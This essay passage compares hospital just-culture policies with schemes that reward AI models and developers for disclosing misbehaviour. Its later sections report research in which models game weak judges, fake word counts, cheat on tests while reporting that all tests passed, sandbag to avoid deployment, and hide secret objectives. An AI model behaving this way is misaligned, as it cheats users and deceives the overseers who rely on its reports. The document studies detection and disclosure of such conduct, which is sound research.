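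Staff may experience a response as punishment even if the policy calls it something else. Heraghty, Rae and Dekker (2020) made this criticism in *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms*, a paper about workers subject to a just-culture policy. This experience can affect reporting. Delta's pilots, for example, left their airline's reporting programme in a dispute over interviews and check rides.

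Junior doctors in the English study gave some support to this view. One registrar, a doctor in specialist training, had heard from a consultant that the stress of an investigation caused many problems even for people it cleared. A participant in the AHRQ webcast also said that employees saw the counselling records in their personnel files as negative. Mayer replied that she did not hear this at her hospital, where the form states that counselling is not corrective action. But staff might not tell a senior safety officer that they disliked it.

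Defenders can fairly answer that some unpleasantness is unavoidable, because a hospital has to find out why a patient was injured, and even the kindest interview may upset the person who made the error. This does not excuse unnecessary delay or secrecy. In the English trust, many investigators had little formal training, and staff often heard about outcomes only through emails and newsletters. The trust could have improved the training and the communication without becoming more lenient.

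In *Improving responses to safety incidents: we need to talk about justice*, Cribb, O'Hara and Waring (2022) objected more broadly that the debate about incidents lacks an adequate account of justice. A culpability algorithm helps a manager decide whether an employee deserves discipline, but an injured patient may also want an explanation, an apology or a say in what changes. The restorative approach that Dekker favours tries to address these needs.

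Fairness between employees is a separate problem. If physicians escape discipline for acts that would get a nurse suspended, as leaders in Pennsylvania suspected, the policy is unjust even if every suspended nurse was reckless. An algorithm could help by making managers apply the same test to everyone, but a hospital would have to compare its decisions by profession to know whether managers had done so.

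### Could poor implementation explain the disappointing results?

Supporters often blame disappointing results, such as those Edwards found, on hospitals that never really adopted the policy. This explanation can be true, as in Pennsylvania and the veterans' hospitals. It is easier to assess at a hospital that clearly put the policy into practice.

The adoption of just culture at the University of North Carolina Medical Center, which has about 850 beds, is better documented than at most hospitals. The hospital joined a statewide just-culture programme in 2006 and soon began briefing and training managers, and Marx visited to give lectures. But it took two years to approve a new disciplinary policy. Mayer thought the hardest part was accepting that the outcome of an error should not determine the response. In 2008, the hospital's score for nonpunitive response to error was still only 39%.

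The new policy refers managers to a culpability algorithm 14 times. They must record how they used it whenever they counsel or discipline an employee, and the employee sees and signs the form. Human resources staff check cases close to dismissal. The hospital's score rose most between the 2008 and 2009 surveys, around the time the policy took effect, and continued to improve afterwards. This suggests changing the disciplinary procedure did more to raise the score than two years of talks and training. But this is only one hospital, with no comparison site, so the rise could have had other causes.

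Mayer said the number of incident reports had not changed. This fits poorly with the theory behind just culture, because staff felt less blamed but apparently did not report more. She suggested that staff were not very motivated to use the reporting system because its lessons were not freely shared with them. Theresa Famolaro, who managed the survey database for AHRQ, was more optimistic. She pointed out that scores for nonpunitive response correlated with all the other scores, and concluded that improving one would improve the rest, including reporting. A correlation cannot establish that, and the hospital Mayer had just described was a counterexample for reporting.

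A supporter who argued that the hospital's just culture was incomplete because it gave staff too little feedback might be right, but would be adding a requirement after the result was known.

To test fairly the defence that just culture failed because it was poorly implemented, researchers would have to define good implementation before they looked at safety. Outside auditors could read disciplinary files and interview staff to find out how often managers punished honest errors, whether harm affected the penalty, and whether people who reported events heard what happened next. Researchers could then use chart reviews to compare harm at hospitals that met the standard with harm at other hospitals. If a study large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit found none, poor implementation could no longer explain the failure.

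Such a study would be expensive if good implementation is rare. If only one hospital in ten met the standard, as in Pennsylvania, researchers would need to audit about 600 hospitals to find 60. They could instead recruit hospitals that wanted to adopt just culture and randomly select which ones received intensive help first. Random selection would also guard against mistaking the effects of good management for those of the policy, a mistake the railway evaluators may have made when they linked implementation to results.

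Even if just culture works when applied well, failures to apply it matter to a hospital deciding whether to adopt it. Some managers at the veterans' hospitals reportedly kept suspending people for errors despite training, coaching and support from national leaders. A hospital with fewer resources might not do any better.

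## What the record implies for rewarding AI systems and developers that disclose

Two kinds of scheme apply something like just culture to artificial intelligence. In the first, a developer trains a model to report its own misbehaviour and does not penalise it for what it admits. In the second, the law requires developers to report incidents or protects employees who report them. In one experiment with the first kind, a model that had always denied having a hidden objective nearly always admitted it after training, but pursued it about as often as before.

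### How a model learns to confess

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, an automated judge or a set of tests scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model can learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user wanted.

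OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to bring such cases to light. A confession is a second output, separate from the answer, in which the model states whether it broke its instructions or cheated. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce one as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a judge scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
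2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. It checks whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties included.
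5. This score affects only the training of the confession. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

When confessions are rewarded separately, a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that a model can use to turn itself in. This is more lenient than just culture because it protects admissions of even deliberate cheating, but a developer who catches the cheating in some other way can still penalise it.

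In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences as though it had succeeded. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

A model that tricks the judge of its answers might be expected to trick the judge of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating gives it the higher expected reward. Denying the cheating might also fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, so an honest confession may succeed more often. Honesty pays when:

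chance that the judge accepts an honest confession > chance that the judge accepts a denial

OpenAI tested this by training both the answers and the confessions against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. As the model learned to fool the judge, the judge caught fewer failures, but the model confessed to a growing share of its failures, eventually close to 100%.

This is good evidence for the argument, but a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points it out. With subtler faults, the same reasoning could favour silence. If, hypothetically, the judge noticed an unmentioned flaw only 1% of the time but misunderstood an honest account of it 5% of the time, silence would succeed 99% of the time and honesty 95%. The word-count experiment cannot show how often real faults are like this.

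### How much misbehaviour goes unconfessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating, breaking instructions and making up facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is easy to misread as the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed. As OpenAI words it, the figure is a share of all test cases, including those where the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour missed depends on how often the model misbehaved, as these hypothetical rates show:

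| Cases in which the model misbehaved | Cases with unconfessed misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 9% |

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved, and less likely to say it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model already made few false admissions.

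The results appeared to get worse on one test. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. These confessions were partly honest, but they left out the motive, which a developer would most need to know.

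OpenAI found that nearly all the unconfessed violations came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed. This is reassuring, but it may also mean that the tests gave the model little reason to lie in its confessions. If so, the gains could come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. A tougher test would be to start with a model that lies about its conduct and check whether training stops the lying.

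### Self-report fine-tuning and later research

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, trained the model to give these answers and then say honestly whether each was true.

The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with an objective it had to keep secret. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors while using only American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

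Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied it. After the training, its answers distinguished almost perfectly between runs with and without a hidden objective. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives the model admitted. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, and the model made false admissions in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden objective. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, up from none before the training.

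This is an impressive jump for a short course of training on school questions, but some of it may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. The model had instructions to conceal its objective, so admitting it meant breaking them. After training, the model followed the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from the user 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the jump but was probably not the main cause. They warn that a model might be less likely to disclose an objective it acquired during training than one it read in a prompt.

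*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) included models trained to lie. Across five settings, the best honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training a separate honest personality into the model worked less well than simpler methods. This gives some reason to doubt that a separate channel for honesty is enough by itself, though the study did not test OpenAI's confessions.

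Results may also differ from one training run to the next. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure. They rewarded correct solutions but not admissions of failure. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, they restarted training ten times from the same midpoint and changed only the later random choices. The share of failures admitted ranged from 11% to 88%.

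OpenAI rewards confessions directly, which may make them more stable. Feng and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models to use a polite phrase. Without a clear rule for when to say it, the models used it between 0% and 90% of the time. With an explicit cue, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A developer who retrains a model should still test its confessions again.

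### Protection for developers and their staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

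Most incidents on the Act's list involve serious harm, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

Like Denmark's aviation law, the Act makes reporting compulsory and exempts the reports from public-records requests, but it does not give immunity to those who report. Danish reports rose sharply under a law that combined all three measures, so we cannot tell from Denmark's experience how much California loses by leaving immunity out.

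The Act also protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections suit an employee who wants to expose a company's conduct, but an engineer who admitted to accidentally switching off a safeguard would have no clear protection against discipline for the mistake itself.

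The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office, and it extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Neither provision guarantees that an honest error will go unpunished.

A scheme closer to those in aviation and on the railways would also cover close calls and protect the people who made the errors. An independent body could receive the reports, remove identifying details and share the lessons with other developers. Confidentiality would probably be harder to keep than in aviation, because so few companies build the most powerful models that a description of an incident might identify the company. One freight railway left C3RS partly over a similar worry, even though its derailments had fallen.

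### Where the comparison with workers breaks down

Just-culture policies leave workers to decide whether to report, whereas training changes the model itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confessions and self-report fine-tuning alter the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model uses for ordinary tasks, so honesty training could affect its other work. The record from hospitals, railways and airlines therefore cannot be used to predict how often a model will confess, but it is more useful for identifying what could go wrong after a model confesses.

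### More disclosures do not mean less misbehaviour

English hospitals that reported more incidents did not have lower mortality. Li and colleagues similarly found that training raised their model's admissions from none to nearly all, but the model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and was no easier for a separate monitoring model to catch. The training raised the reporting probability in the reports identity with little change in the number of events.

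Li and colleagues measured misbehaviour separately from admissions, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. But others may mistake the number of confessions for a safety record. At the admission rates Feng and colleagues found, a model that failed at 500 tasks could admit to anywhere from about 130 to 450 of those failures. A model that admitted to 450 would look far worse on a simple count than one that admitted to 130, although it would be just as capable and easier to supervise.

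### Rewards can attract unhelpful reports

Some workers at railway Site 4 filed reports with little detail because they mainly wanted the protection. Companies that could reduce their penalties by disclosing environmental violations mostly disclosed minor ones. An AI model could similarly learn to confess to trivial faults and leave out a serious one, or to confess to things it had not done.

AI models sometimes make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of models with implanted quirks and a control model without one. The control model still confessed in specific terms to goals that sounded harmful, such as maximising user engagement and collecting data, and the wording of the question largely determined the details. Across 14 models with quirks, the confession rate also varied greatly with the question. An investigator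 therefore cannot take a detailed confession as proof, though these results do not show that rewarding confessions causes false ones.

The AI studies meet this lesson reasonably well in the laboratory. Li and colleagues counted false admissions and found very few. Barak and colleagues gave their judge a definition of the specific misbehaviour in each test, so confessing to an unrelated minor fault did not count as a success. OpenAI also keeps the rewards for the answer and the confession separate, so a model cannot increase the reward for its answer by misbehaving and then confessing. Confession training might still encourage misbehaviour indirectly, through the weights that both outputs share. Researchers could check this by comparing models trained with and without it.

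Developers might respond to leniency much as polluting companies did. If a regulator reduced penalties for every incident a company disclosed, the company could submit hundreds of harmless ones and cite them as evidence of openness. California's narrow list makes this less likely, but it also leaves out most close calls, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a hazard. A scheme for close calls could protect the people who report them without crediting the company for the number of reports.

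### Someone has to fix the cause

US airlines kept reporting the same problems quarter after quarter, and a model's confession can also change nothing. The model's admission about the 12-word and 18-word sentences does not by itself help the user who asked for them or stop the next model from learning the same trick.

The obvious fix in that case is to replace the weak judge with a program that counts words. This is an inference from the example, but it resembles repairing the damaged switches that railway crews had reported. An AI developer may have an advantage over a hospital, which has to change what happens on each ward, because correcting one flawed training task could improve every copy of the next model.

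Using confessions directly to train away the misbehaviour they reveal would be riskier. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this would favour both honest models that behave well and dishonest models that behave badly and hide it. It reports that the researchers kept confession training separate from ordinary training on tasks to avoid this. In aviation, committee members similarly hesitated to recommend corrective action in case it discouraged future reports. Fixing the task instead of penalising the confession should reduce the conflict, although a model could still learn to conceal faults if concealment kept earning a higher reward elsewhere.

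The AI researchers have not yet applied this lesson in any of their studies. They measured whether models disclosed their misbehaviour, but not whether the disclosures led to repairs that made it rarer. Laws on incident reporting can easily have the same weakness. The EU at least asks developers for information about corrective measures, but a regulator would still have to find out whether they worked.

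### A test that does not depend on disclosures

The railway evaluators could count derailments whether or not a worker had reported anything. Laboratory researchers can also measure misbehaviour without relying on reports, and this is the lesson that the AI studies follow best. Li and colleagues knew which runs had a hidden objective because they had put it there, and they checked separately whether the model had achieved it. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) also used task outcomes in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, and found that training GPT-4.1 to flag its own misbehaviour cut the rate of successful but undetected misbehaviour from 56% to 6%.

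Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared how often models said they would take a shortcut with how often they cheated on programming tasks. The two were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.30 that could easily be due to chance. The study covered five models and used different tasks for the two measures, so it cannot rule out a stronger relationship. Stated willingness to report was also a poor guide to how often the railway workers reported.

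The same researchers found 264 cases of cheating by three models. The model clearly explained to the user that the tests conflicted with the instructions in only 27% of them, so a count of open admissions would have missed most of the cheating. Some models reported that all the tests had passed, which was true but left out how they had made them pass.

Independent measurement is harder once a model is in use, because nobody knows in advance which answers involve cheating. OpenAI can train confessions without knowing this, which makes the method practical on ordinary tasks, but evaluators need some way to find out. A developer could keep a secret set of test tasks where cheating is possible and easy to verify, and have outside reviewers examine a random sample of real work, including work where the model confessed to nothing.

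A trial could then test whether disclosure leads to safer behaviour. A developer could train one group of models with confessions and use what they revealed to repair faulty training tasks. A second group would get the same training and as much repair effort, but engineers would find the faults without confessions. Each group would need several training runs, because Feng and colleagues found large differences between repeats. If the first group cheated less on the secret tests, the developer would have evidence that confessions helped prevent misbehaviour as well as reveal it.
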